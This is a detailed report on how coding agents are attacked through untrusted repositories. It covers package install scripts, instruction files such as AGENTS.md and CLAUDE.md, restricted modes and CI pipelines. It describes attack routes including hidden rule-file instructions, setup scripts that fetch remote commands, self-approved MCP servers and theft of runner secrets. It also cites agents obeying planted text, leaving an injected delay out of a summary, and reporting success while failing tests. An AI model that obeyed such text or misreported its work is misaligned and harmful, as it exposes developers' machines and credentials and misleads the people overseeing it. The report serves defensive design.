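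Some users objected, including web developer Katja Lutz, who complained that pnpm was supposed to be a drop-in replacement for npm and asked why people who wanted the protection couldn't turn scripts off with an option. Brandon Cheng, a pnpm contributor, expected a painful adjustment but thought people would be thankful after about a year. Lutz's suggestion would have kept existing projects working, but like Cursor's optional trust check, it would have protected only people who already knew about the danger.

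By default, Bun runs lifecycle scripts only for dependencies on its built-in list of trusted packages, which has about 400 entries according to npm's proposal. According to Bun's *Lifecycle scripts*, the list applies only to packages from the npm registry, so a package from elsewhere can't gain trust by copying a listed name. If a project supplies its own list, Bun ignores the built-in one, so an empty list blocks every dependency's scripts.

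Yarn began blocking these scripts by default later than 2020, the date npm's proposal gives. Yarn announced on 17 April 2026 that its setting for running them "now defaults to `false`", and the release notes for Yarn 4.14.0 list the same change.

GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced npm's new default in June, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed it in July. The default also covers packages that contain build instructions but no install script, which npm used to compile automatically. Attackers had already started using such packages to avoid scanners that looked only for scripts. Unless the developer allows them, npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come directly from Git repositories or web addresses, which closes the route GitHub had warned about in February.

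Not everyone has the new default in late 2026, because npm usually comes with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. WordPress paused its move to npm 12 and chose Node.js 24.20, which includes npm 11.19. npm 11 still runs dependency scripts by default and lists the unreviewed ones afterwards. WordPress instead configured npm to deny every dependency's install script and to fail the install if there was one that nobody had reviewed.

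### What breaks when npm skips a script

Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, writes that npm 12 reports success even when it has skipped a script. If the script was supposed to compile part of a package, a program that uses the package fails later, when it tries to load the missing part. Gooding's examples include the database package better-sqlite3 and the password package bcrypt. Cypress and Playwright, which test websites in a real browser, also need approval because their scripts download programs.

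A late failure could be a particular problem with a coding agent. A model that meets the error will probably look for the usual fix, which is to approve the script, and npm has an option that approves all the waiting scripts at once. npm can list each script's command, but Gooding notes that the list doesn't show what the command does, such as whether it contacts a server or reads secrets, so a developer asked to approve it has little to judge it by. pnpm 11's default is better here because the install stops at the unreviewed script, when it is still clear what is being decided.

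npm does limit how long an approval lasts. According to npm's documentation, an approval covers only the installed version by default, while a refusal covers every version. The proposal also requires npm to identify a package by where it came from, because a malicious package can claim a trusted name. This avoids the weakness behind MCPoison, an approval tied only to a name.

### When the approvals come with the project

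These defaults protect developers from their project's dependencies, but not from the project itself. npm's proposal lets the project's own install scripts run because they are "under the developer's direct control", and Yarn's documentation says they are "assumed to be safe". Both descriptions are reasonable for developers working on their own code, but not for a developer who has just downloaded a stranger's repository, because the stranger wrote those scripts.

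Teams share their lists of allowed scripts through the repository so that colleagues don't have to review every package again. A hostile project could therefore add a malicious dependency and approve its script in advance. Under npm's proposal, npm ignores the user's own list when the project has one.

Claude Code's early server flaw worked much the same way, and Anthropic treated it as a vulnerability. The package managers' design rests on the assumption that someone who runs an install has already decided to trust the project. An agent that installs dependencies before anyone has consented would break this assumption, even with the newest version of npm.

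An agent could use npm's option to ignore all scripts, both the project's own and those of its dependencies. But because of the flaw involving Git dependencies, this option was not always enough, and npm might still contact servers that the project had chosen. It is simpler to wait for consent before installing anything.

Waiting also works in languages whose package managers have no approval list. *Install script allowlists* reports that most package managers, including Ruby's RubyGems, still run a package's installation code by default. Rust's Cargo runs dependency code when it compiles a project and has no setting to prevent this. PHP's Composer has asked before activating each plugin since 2021, and OCaml's opam runs package builds in a sandbox without network access.

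### 0DIN's apparently clean repository

Consent to install a project doesn't settle what the agent may run during setup. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a freshly cloned project running, and the agent ended up giving an attacker control of the developer's machine. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, published the demonstration in June 2026 in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*.

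The project's notes described an ordinary first-time set-up. Claude Code read them, installed the required packages and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error. According to the error message, the developer had to run a set-up command first. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script from the repository. The script fetched text from a source the attacker controlled and ran it as a command.

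Hall and Engelbrecht write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command. They call the set-up step "pre-authorised" but don't say which permission mode Claude Code was using. In manual mode, the agent would normally have asked before running a shell command. Even then, the developer would have seen only the routine command from the project's notes. The terminal printed two lines, reporting that set-up had begun and that the environment was ready.

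They also claim that the repository contained no malicious code and that every file would pass review. The attacker's final command was never in the repository, but the script that fetched and ran it was, and a careful reviewer should be suspicious of any script that runs whatever a remote source returns. The post describes a single demonstration and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often an agent would notice it.

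Hall and Engelbrecht call the demonstration indirect prompt injection, but it borders on ordinary obedience. The developer wanted the project running, and the set-up command looked like part of the job, so the project's text didn't have to turn the agent away from its task. Training a model to ignore hostile instructions may therefore help less here than against a message telling the agent to do something unrelated.

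npm 12's default would not have stopped this attack, because the project used Python and the dangerous command was part of its own set-up. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that an agent show what a set-up command will really run, including the contents of any scripts and anything those scripts download. An agent can show a script in the repository fairly easily. Downloaded content is harder, because the attacker can change it between the preview and the run. A sandbox that blocks network access would have stopped the script from fetching the command. The developer would have had to allow some access to install the packages, but could have limited it to the package registry and turned it off again before running the set-up command.

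### What manifest and lock files can tell an agent

An agent can learn a good deal about a project without installing anything. A JavaScript manifest lists the project's direct dependencies, their acceptable versions and the commands for jobs such as running tests. The lock file adds the exact version of each package, including indirect dependencies. It usually also records where each package came from and an integrity value, a fingerprint of the expected download.

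The agent can use this information to tell the user which framework the project uses or which command probably runs the tests. It can also point out warning signs, such as a dependency from a web address instead of the registry, or a long list of scripts that the project has already approved. The agent's own code can extract these details as plain text, without running a package manager. Passing the text to the model carries the usual risk of prompt injection.

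These files only list what the project's author says it needs. They can't show which packages are already installed or whether a package is safe, and an attacker may have altered the lock file. According to npm's proposal, GitHub hides large lock-file changes by default, so few reviewers read them closely. Yarn's hardened mode compares the lock file with the registry, but this slows installs and requires network access. pnpm now rejects lock-file entries that lack an integrity value, but a matching value proves only that the download is the package the lock file describes, which could still be malicious.

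Reading the files works less well when the manifest is a program. Manifests for Gradle and for Mix, Elixir's build tool, can calculate their dependencies as they run. An agent can still pick out the package names in the text, but it should tell the user that the list may be incomplete and wait for consent before running the file to get the rest.

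## Instruction files: what restricted modes let an agent read

An instruction file has no effect until a model reads it, whereas an agent's own code can find a test command in a manifest without the model. Older editors let people read anything in an untrusted folder, but with a coding agent, the model can read the files too. Makers of editors and agents disagree about whether the model should see a project's text before the user has trusted the project.

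### How an instruction file reaches the model

At the start of a session, Claude Code reads the CLAUDE.md files in the current folder and the folders above it. According to Anthropic, it delivers them in full as a user message right after the system prompt. Codex joins the AGENTS.md files it finds between the project's top folder and the current one, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents.

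An ordinary source file usually reaches the model by a different route, as the output of a tool the model calls to open it. OpenAI's 2024 rules for its models, quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required the models to assume that attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions in them as information.

NVIDIA describes AGENTS.md as context that agents trust by design. Claude Code gives the model its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md, in the same form as the user's requests. Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as context, "not enforced configuration", so the model can disregard it. But the model can't tell from the file's position whether the user or a stranger wrote it.

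These files are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top folder of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

Some instruction files load after start-up. Claude Code loads a subfolder's instruction file when the model first reads something in that subfolder, and *Harness Engineering* reports similar behaviour in Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe and OpenCode. A restricted mode that only checks for instruction files at the start of a session would miss these. OpenCode can also fetch instruction files from web addresses. If a project can supply the address, loading the file sends a message from the developer's machine before the model reads any of it, which fails the working test.

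### What six products hold back

Theia IDE turns off all its AI features in restricted mode. The chat panel stays visible but shows a message and a button for managing trust. Theia also doesn't load the project's prompt templates, which could otherwise add text to an agent's system prompt, and it ignores the project's AI settings, including any that would change when tools need confirmation. However, Theia still loads extensions whose authors haven't declared them safe or unsafe in untrusted folders, while VS Code turns most of those off. A third-party AI extension might therefore keep working in Theia when the built-in features don't.

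CoCo Desktop, a coding environment from the data company Snowflake, takes a similar approach. Snowflake's *Security* describes a trust request that replaces the chat until the user accepts. Until then, the project's hooks, MCP servers and AGENTS.md have no effect, and the agent can't read files. People can still edit text and use the terminal, whereas VS Code blocks the terminal by default. Snowflake labels this restricted mode a preview.

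Google's Gemini CLI remains usable in an untrusted folder. Its *Trusted Folders* lists the features the agent turns off, including the project's settings, MCP servers and custom commands. The agent also ignores environment files, which let a project redirect Codex's settings folder. It asks before running any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic acceptance everywhere else. However, folder trust is off by default, so these protections apply only to users who have enabled it.

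The documentation is less clear about instruction files. Gemini CLI calls them memory, and its documentation says that in an untrusted folder the tool does not automatically load them "from directories specified in local settings". Read narrowly, this protection could exclude a GEMINI.md file in the project's top folder. *Harness Engineering* reports from the source code that folder trust controls the loading of these files, which suggests the protection is broader than the documentation's wording.

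Gemini CLI also scans the folder before it asks about trust. It shows the user any commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs) and settings that override the user's own, and it warns about dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. The scan passes the working test because the agent's own code only reads the files and displays the results. But it doesn't list instruction files, so a user could read everything it shows and still not know that the project has one.

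Posit Assistant, an agent for data analysis, checks a new project for AGENTS.md and a project settings file, according to Posit's *Permissions & Trust*. If it finds either, it shows a preview and asks the user to trust the project or open it in restricted mode, so that untrusted projects can't inject prompts or approve dangerous actions. In restricted mode, the assistant doesn't load instruction files, asks before every action and can't start subagents, which are further agents that take on part of a job.

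Asking the user only when a project has an instruction file should reduce the number of prompts. Based on the counts in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, about 22% of popular repositories have an AGENTS.md in the top folder, so most projects would open without a question. But a project without an instruction file can still have a hostile README, which the model may read as soon as the user gives it a task.

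IBM states the rule for instruction files most plainly. It says that in an untrusted folder its agent, Bob, does not read AGENTS.md or the project's other rules, but the user can keep working with Bob and approve each tool call. IBM's separate documentation for the command-line version, *Trusted folders*, repeats Gemini CLI's narrower wording almost exactly.

In restricted mode, Zed doesn't process the project's settings file or start the language servers and MCP servers that the project configures, although servers the user has installed globally still run. Zed's documentation of the mode doesn't mention instruction files or the AI chat.

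| Product | Can the user work with the model in an untrusted project? | Does the model get the project's instruction files automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Theia | No | No, because the AI features are off |
| CoCo Desktop | No | No |
| Gemini CLI, with folder trust on | Yes, approving each tool | No, according to the source-code study |
| Posit Assistant | Yes, approving each action | No |
| IBM Bob | Yes, approving each tool | No |
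| Zed | Not documented | Not documented |

Five of the six therefore hold instruction files back, and the main disagreement is whether the model should work at all. Theia and CoCo Desktop switch it off, as VS Code does. The other three let it read the project when asked, so it can still open AGENTS.md as an ordinary file. The text still reaches the model that way, though as tool output it should carry less weight.

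### The Rules File Backdoor

The first widely reported attack through instruction files came in March 2025. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner of Pillar Security described instructions hidden in the rule files that both products load. The model could read the hidden text, but a person could not see it. Developers share such files on public sites and rarely check them.

Karliner then asked Cursor for a simple web page. The page included a script from a site the attacker controlled, and Cursor's reply did not mention the script. SC Media reported that Copilot behaved the same way.

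Cursor decided that the risk was the user's responsibility, and kept to that after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub replied that users must review the suggestions they accept. A careful reviewer could have caught the added script, which was visible in the generated page, but the instructions were invisible to anyone reading the rule file. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains this kind of hidden text. A developer who only opens the file in an editor won't see that warning, and a preview like Posit's would be of little use unless it revealed hidden characters.

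### How often planted instructions work

Later in 2025, Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured the problem in *Your AI, My Shell*. They placed 314 malicious instructions in rule files, opened the projects in Cursor and Copilot, and asked the agents for ordinary work such as tidying the code. Both editors could run commands without approval. Depending on the editor, model and project, the agent ran a command matching the attacker's aim in 41% to 84% of tests.

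When Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, these commands had fully carried out the intended action in about 90% of the successful attacks. The user's request made little difference. In a smaller test, 18 of 20 attacks worked even though the request didn't mention the rule file. The editor mattered more, since the same Claude model followed the instructions in 69.1% of tests in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot.

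Those models are now old, and the tests don't show whether an instruction file is more dangerous than any other file. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of attack on several agents. In one, the hostile text was already in a file that the agent loads automatically, such as AGENTS.md. In the other, the agent came across the text in ordinary content during its work.

Codex, running GPT-5.4, carried out 65% of the attacks in automatically loaded files and 23.3% of those in ordinary content. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, carried out 21.7% and 16.7%. But Claude Code completed only half of the legitimate tasks in the tests with automatically loaded files, while Codex completed 81.7%, so Claude Code may have avoided some attacks only because it didn't get far enough to carry them out.

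Li and colleagues also compared five kinds of automatically loaded file in personal assistants such as OpenClaw. Attacks through AGENTS.md succeeded most often, at 50.9% on average, which they link to the authority that agents give the file. All these rates are probably higher than an average attacker would achieve, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on a trial agent. An older set of attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time against the same GPT and Claude models. The gap between the two Codex figures is more informative than either figure alone, although only 30 tests used ordinary content.

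More recent results are mixed. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks, and another four in the READMEs of two million popular repositories. When they replayed the 43 against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% and the other four carried out none. Several models identified the injection.

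This is good news for developers who mostly open well-known projects, but the study covered only hidden text, did not examine AGENTS.md, and could not include repositories that an attacker sends privately to a job applicant. It used whatever attacks people had posted, whereas Li and colleagues selected theirs for success, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

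Even a harmless instruction file can affect agents very differently. In an October 2026 experiment described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri gave four current agents the same 278-word file while they worked on small programs. Three agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, but Codex's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The file's instructions were to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add a safeguard against duplicate requests that these tasks didn't call for. Codex added the safeguard, and in 11 of its 36 steps it reported success while failing more than half of the hidden tests.

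Dhuri ran each combination once, and his tests favoured agents that put the task ahead of the file. A different tester might have praised Codex for following the project's rules. Even so, a stranger who writes an instruction file has more influence over some agents than others, and the user can't easily tell which kind is running.

Delaying the file does little harm by comparison. Dhuri cites an evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files made agents explore more and cost more to run, without clearly helping them complete more tasks. A team may still want its conventions followed, but that can wait until someone has trusted the project.

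Screening the files is a weaker alternative. According to *Harness Engineering*, Hermes Agent scans each instruction file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on malicious rule files. The detectors either missed most of the files or raised many false alarms. The researchers had refined those files by repeated trial, so a clumsier attack would be easier to catch. Still, as with tool descriptions, scanning is not enough protection before consent.

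### Letting a model read first, without tools

IBM advises users working with unfamiliar code to start Bob in untrusted mode, "to understand the project before granting trust". In that mode, Bob still has its tools but asks before using them. A stricter design would remove the tools. The agent's own code would pass the project's text to the model, which could only write a description for the user.

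There is a good case for letting a model read a project before the user decides whether to trust it. A person facing a trust prompt often knows little about the project, and reading all the code could take days. Gemini CLI's scan can reveal that a project defines a hook, but a model could explain what the hook's script does. It might also have flagged that the set-up script in 0DIN's demonstration ran whatever a remote source returned. If the project's text did take control of the model, the model would have no terminal to use.

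Taking away tools also seems to address the riskiest part of the agent's work. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,920 runs of Codex in real repositories with added scripts that tried to send out a secret. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, but in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug, which involves more reading and less running of existing files. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not significantly reduce successful attacks, often because the agent gave the warning after running the script. If the agent couldn't run scripts, it could still warn the user before anyone else ran them.

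The user will rely on the model's description when answering the trust prompt. An attacker who can get the model to leave out a malicious hook, or describe it as routine, doesn't need the model to run anything, because the hook will run once the user clicks yes.

Models seem worse at resisting subtle manipulation than obviously destructive orders. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises tests in which hostile text reached models through tool output. The models resisted obviously destructive orders, such as unauthorised purchases, 88% to 97% of the time, but resisted subtler instructions, including ones to state something false, only about 50% of the time. These tests did not involve judging whether a project was safe, so the rate for that task could be quite different.

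NVIDIA's security researchers have shown that text in a project can distort a summary. daily.dev's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how a malicious dependency rewrote AGENTS.md while Codex was building a program. Codex then added a delay the user had not requested and left it out of its account of the work. Comments in the code were meant to stop a second agent, which summarised the pull request, from mentioning the delay too. OpenAI concluded that this added little to the risk of a compromised dependency. That is fair with regard to damage, since a dependency that runs during a build can already do almost anything, but it does not address the risk to someone who relies on a summary to decide whether to run the build.

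People are also poor judges of unfamiliar code, and a README can mislead them without any prompt injection, so a summary that is sometimes wrong could still be better than an unaided guess. But users may trust reassurance from their own agent more than the same words from a stranger, and an attacker can keep revising a repository and testing it on the same model until the summary raises no concerns. No published experiment seems to have compared people's trust decisions with and without such a summary.

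The project's text would also go to the model provider, unless the model runs on the developer's own machine. This hardly matters for a public repository, which anyone can read, but it matters a great deal for a client's archive or a private folder that the developer opened by mistake. An agent that sent the text automatically would fail the working test, as Claude Code did with its early requests. If the developer asks for a summary after learning where the text will go, the developer has caused it to be sent. Permission to send the text is much narrower than trust in the project, and the agent can ask for it separately.

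Even without tools, a model can leak information through its reply. When a chat window displays an image from an outside address, it contacts that address, and a manipulated model could put information from the conversation into the address. In restricted mode, Theia blocks such images in its AI chat. An agent offering a summary should therefore show the reply as plain text, and should not give the model the user's own files or notes from earlier sessions. If the user then trusts the project, the agent should start a new conversation. Otherwise the hostile text would still be in the model's context when it got its tools back, which is the ordering problem in Dongol's examples.

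With those limits, a summary is worth offering if the agent presents it as a search for warning signs and never as a finding that the project is safe. If the summary mentions a script that downloads and runs code, the user can check that script. But if it contains no warnings, the user can't tell whether the project is harmless or the attacker succeeded. The agent's own code should therefore list the hooks, servers and install scripts beside the summary, because wording in the project can't make an ordinary program leave out an entry.

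The agent should also handle text that the user can't see. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, removing hidden comments stopped every attack that had worked. Showing the comments to the user would be more informative than silently deleting them. Hidden text is not proof of bad intent, however. Of the 107 popular repositories whose READMEs contained hidden text for AI agents, 80 had text meant to influence what an agent wrote, 23 had text meant to restrict or identify agents, and four contained attacks.

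## Gemini CLI in automated pipelines: no person to ask

Many teams run coding agents in build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and publish software. The agent starts in headless mode, and nobody is there to read a trust prompt. In April 2026 Google disclosed that Gemini CLI had automatically trusted the current folder in such jobs. Claude Code's ordinary headless mode still runs a project's hooks in folders that nobody has trusted.

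### What an agent does in a pipeline

On GitHub, a project's owner describes a job in a workflow file, and GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, runs the job when a chosen event occurs. For example, a stranger's pull request can start a job that downloads their version of the code onto a machine called a runner and launches an agent with a prewritten request to review the change. The agent posts its comments and the job ends. Some owners also use agents to label new issues, which almost anyone can open on a public project.

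The runner holds secrets because the job has to act on the project's behalf. The agent needs a key for the model provider, and usually a token to comment on or change the repository. Adversa AI notes that a pipeline may also hold deploy keys, signing certificates and cloud credentials. These can be worth more than one developer's keys, because a thief who can publish a release under the project's name can reach everyone who installs it.

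The runner has no terminal to show a trust prompt, and a job that waited for an answer would hang until the service cancelled it. The owner could only have consented while writing the workflow, before the stranger's change existed. The whole run therefore takes place before anyone has consented to that change. Under a strict application of the working test, the agent could never run the project's tests, which is often part of its job. Either somebody has to consent in another way, or the agent has to do less.

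### Google's advisory

Google published its advisory on 24 April 2026 with a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. According to OSV's copy, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), earlier versions of Gemini CLI automatically trusted the current folder in headless mode and loaded configuration and environment variables from its files. If the job was reviewing a pull request, whoever opened the pull request could have written those files. Google warned that malicious environment variables in the project's settings folder could let an attacker run code.

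The attacker's commands ran before the agent's sandbox had started, according to a Novee Security report quoted by The Hacker News. Turning the sandbox on therefore didn't protect the owner. Kovacs, in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks*, adds that the attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model. Gemini CLI loaded the settings during start-up, so a more cautious model would not have prevented the attack.

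Elad Meged of Novee found this flaw. The advisory also covers a second flaw, found by Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, in which the mode that approves every tool call ignored the owner's list of permitted commands.

The advisory applies to every Gemini CLI release before 0.39.1, and to a preview of 0.40.0 that Google fixed in the next preview. It also applies to versions before 0.1.22 of run-gemini-cli, the step that owners add to a GitHub workflow. That step normally fetches the newest Gemini CLI, but owners whose workflow specified a version had to update it themselves. The flaw had no CVE number when The Hacker News reported it. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* now lists it as CVE-2026-12537, and ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, published a notice under that number that mentions no active exploitation.

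Google knew that the fix would disrupt some working pipelines. From version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI requires explicit trust before it processes a project's configuration in headless mode. Jobs that relied on the old behaviour can't load the project's settings until their owners declare trust with a command-line flag or an environment variable.

It is less clear what happens when an owner declares nothing. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, a headless run in an untrusted folder stops with an error, but only if folder trust is on, and it is off by default. The advisory mentions no such exception. The two documents also give slightly different names for the environment variable. An owner should therefore test an upgraded pipeline with a harmless project setting to see whether Gemini CLI ignores it.

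### Claude Code's action and the March fix

Two weeks after Google's advisory, Adversa AI described a similar gap in Claude Code in its TrustFall report. Anthropic's official GitHub Action, a packaged step like Google's, starts Claude Code through a programming interface, so no trust prompt appears. According to Adversa, the action also enables every MCP server the project lists. A hostile project therefore only had to list a server and did not need to approve it in a settings file. Seconds after Adversa's test job started, the researchers received all the runner's environment variables, including a secret they had planted.

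Anthropic had already fixed a very similar flaw in March. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) explains that the action downloaded the pull request's branch, read the server list in it and enabled every server. A stranger could open a pull request with a malicious list and collect the job's secrets once a maintainer or an automatic trigger started the action. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) describes the fix: before Claude Code starts, the action restores the server list and Claude's settings folder from the base branch, the branch the change would merge into.

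According to Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026), the security firm reported the flaw on 12 February. The next day, a HackerOne bot classed the report as informative, on the grounds that the flaw was a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day. On 25 March, Tenable confirmed that the fix seemed to work. Tenable lists 1.0.78 as the fixed version, but both OSV records list 1.0.74, so 1.0.78 or later is the safer choice.

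Anthropic's flaw received a severity score of 5.3, about half of Google's. One reason may be that an authorized person or an automatic trigger has to start the action on the malicious pull request. This requirement is not much of an obstacle, because a maintainer who asks the agent to review a stranger's change is using the action for its main purpose.

Adversa's post doesn't mention the March fix. It gives the version of Claude Code the researchers tested, but not the version of the action. They may have used an old version of the action or put the server list on the main branch, where the fix would have left it in place. Adversa's claim that the attack works against every branch was therefore probably out of date for owners who used a current version of the action. The wider concern still applies to teams that start Claude Code directly in a pipeline, and to Anthropic's lower-level action,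 which doesn't restore configuration from the base branch, according to Anthropic's security notes for the action.

Adversa recommends pinning the action to an exact version, which protects a pipeline if someone tampers with a later release. But pinning also delays fixes. Owners who followed the moving version label received the March fix automatically, while those who had pinned a vulnerable version had to update it themselves. Anthropic published its advisory in June, more than two months after the fix, so some of them may not have known they needed to update.

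### What Claude Code loads in headless mode

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code in a direct headless run executes the hooks in a project's settings file and connects to the MCP servers the project lists, "even in a folder you've never trusted". It also skips the separate approval prompt for each server.

According to the same documentation, a headless run starts in manual mode by default, and Claude Code denies any action the model proposes that needs approval unless the owner has connected another program to answer. So when nobody is present, Claude Code refuses an unapproved command from the model but runs one from the project's hooks. This is backwards for a stranger's project, because the model might propose a harmless command for a good reason, while the owner has no idea why a stranger added a hook.

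Anthropic offers a safer option called bare mode, which skips both the project's and the user's hooks, MCP servers, plugins, skills and instruction files. Anthropic recommends it for scripts and plans to make it the default for headless runs in a future release. The documentation presents bare mode mainly as a way to start faster and get the same result on every machine, so an owner worried about security could overlook it.

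Bare mode can't use a subscription login, so an owner who signs in with one has to set up an API key. A team that relies on its instruction file has to pass that file to the agent explicitly. Anthropic also doesn't list the environment variables in a project's settings among the things bare mode skips, so owners shouldn't assume that it ignores them.

### Four substitutes for an answer

Agent makers and pipeline owners have four main ways to manage without a trust prompt, and they can combine them.

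| Approach | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as refusal | Gemini CLI since version 0.39.1 | Jobs that need the project's settings or tool servers |
| Let the owner declare trust in advance | Gemini CLI's flag and environment variable | Nothing, but a stranger's configuration can load again |
| Take configuration from the reviewed branch | Claude Code's GitHub Action since March 2026 | Tests of changes to the agent's own configuration |
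| Keep secrets away from the run | GitHub credentials in Anthropic's cloud sessions | Jobs that have to publish, deploy or sign something |

Refusal is the best starting point because it is safe even if the owner has never thought about the problem. A code review can often go ahead without the project's settings, but a job that needs a particular tool server will fail or give a poorer result. Stopping with a clear error is better than silently ignoring the settings, because the owner then knows what has changed. Ignoring the whole settings file can also remove useful restrictions, such as a team's ban on certain commands. Claude Code's rule for interactive use would work here as well, since it applies a project's restrictions immediately but withholds its permissions until someone trusts the project.

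Developers of an agent that refuses by default also have to decide whether trust from an earlier session counts. In the coding agent from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, a headless run won't execute a repository's hooks without a separate opt-in, even if someone trusted the folder in an earlier interactive session. LangChain's reason is that the person operating the headless run may never have seen the trust prompt. The folder's contents may also have changed, since a scheduled job can download a new branch into a folder that someone trusted a month earlier.

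An owner who declares trust in advance makes the decision once for every future run. This is reasonable in a private repository where all the contributors are colleagues who can already run code in the pipeline. It suits public projects much less well, because the owner is vouching for code that nobody has written yet. The declaration also has to be stored where a pull request can't change it, or a stranger could supply it.

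Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* asks owners to work out where a job's data comes from. If it all comes from trusted people, owners can declare trust immediately. If strangers can supply some of it, owners should secure the job before declaring trust. Google recommends giving the job as few permissions as possible, limiting the agent to a few tools for reading and searching, and having a maintainer deliberately start each review.

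These are good precautions, but both groups of owners end up setting the same variable. In a job that downloads a stranger's branch, that variable makes Gemini CLI load project settings again, which the April fix had stopped. Limiting the model's tools doesn't help, because the flaw Meged found didn't involve the model. Having a maintainer start the review only helps if that person checks the configuration files first. Reducing the job's permissions only limits what an attacker can do after getting in. An owner who declares trust to get a broken pipeline working again could easily end up almost as exposed as before the upgrade.

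Taking configuration from the reviewed branch avoids most of this. Project members control that branch, so the team's hooks and servers keep working and a stranger can't change them by opening a pull request. The main drawback is for contributors who want to improve the configuration, because the agent reviews their change under the old settings. If the agent then commits every changed file, it may also accidentally undo their edits. Both problems are small compared with giving away the project's credentials.

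This approach depends on a careful earlier review, and Donenfeld and Vanunu found that reviewers rarely check settings as closely as code. It also covers only the files that the action restores. The record of Anthropic's fix mentions the settings folder and the server list but not a CLAUDE.md file in the project's top folder, so that file could still come from the stranger. In the guidance for its own action, OpenAI tells owners to treat instruction files from a pull request as untrusted input.

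In its security notes, Anthropic suggests a stricter arrangement for jobs that run with the repository's secrets. The owner downloads the base branch into the main folder and, if the agent needs the stranger's files, puts those in a subfolder. Claude Code then starts in the reviewed project and treats the stranger's files as extra material. The separation is incomplete because Claude Code still loads the stranger's skills from a folder added this way, even in bare mode.

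Even when the configuration is trusted, the agent may run the project's tests, which the stranger may also have written. Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach limits the damage but is harder than it looks. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) examines the workflow that Google used to label new issues in Gemini CLI's own repository. The workflow was designed to withhold the repository token from the agent, but an earlier step in the job had saved a copy on disk, where the agent could read it.

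That token couldn't change the project's code, but it could start another workflow that had permission to. After relaxing the instructions meant to restrain the model, Pillar reproduced the whole route in its own copies of the workflows and gained the ability to change the main branch. The test shows what an attacker could have reached if the model had obeyed the attacker under the original instructions, but not how often it would have. Google disabled the workflow in several repositories. In August, *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) described another route, from a public issue on Gemini CLI to one of Google's cloud projects.

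Lisichkin concludes that the agent must have no way to reach a secret, and that removing the secret from the agent's own environment is not enough. Anthropic's cloud sessions come closer to this. The virtual machine that runs the agent never holds the user's GitHub credentials. It has a short-lived credential for that session only, and a separate server adds the real ones to each request. A malicious program could still misuse the connection during the session, but it couldn't steal the GitHub credentials and use them later.

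A review job needs credentials to reach the model and post the result. An owner can split the work into two jobs. The first reads the stranger's code and writes a review, and the second posts the review as plain text without ever opening that code. The first job still needs access to the model, but the owner can give it a key with a low spending limit. Jobs that publish or sign software can't work this way because they need powerful credentials, so they should run only after a maintainer has merged the change.

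## The TrustFall dispute: what one yes authorises

Anthropic and Cursor fixed several of the earlier flaws by delaying an action until the user had answered the trust prompt. This protects people who decline or haven't yet decided. For someone who says yes, the delay helps only if the prompt gave them a fair chance to say no. If they didn't realise that saying yes would start a stranger's program, the program still runs, a few seconds later.

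For a trust prompt to stop an attack, the user has to read it, have some reason to suspect the project, and then refuse. A prompt that everyone reads can still protect almost nobody if few readers are suspicious, or if few of those who are suspicious refuse. A prompt with the same wording for every project gives no reason to suspect this one, so the user has only what they already know about where the code came from.

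### One keypress in four agents

On 7 May 2026, Adversa AI published TrustFall, a study of four agents that run in a terminal: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, accepting the folder immediately started the MCP servers that the project listed. Each prompt had yes already selected, so pressing Enter was enough. The servers then ran with the developer's access, outside any sandbox, before the model had done anything.

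According to Anthropic, interactive Claude Code sessions normally show a second prompt asking the user to approve the servers on a project's list. In TrustFall the developer never saw that prompt, because the project's settings file had already approved the server. Check Point had used the same self-approval in 2025, when the server started before the user answered the trust prompt. Anthropic's fix made the server wait for that answer, but the project could still approve its own server once the user had said yes.

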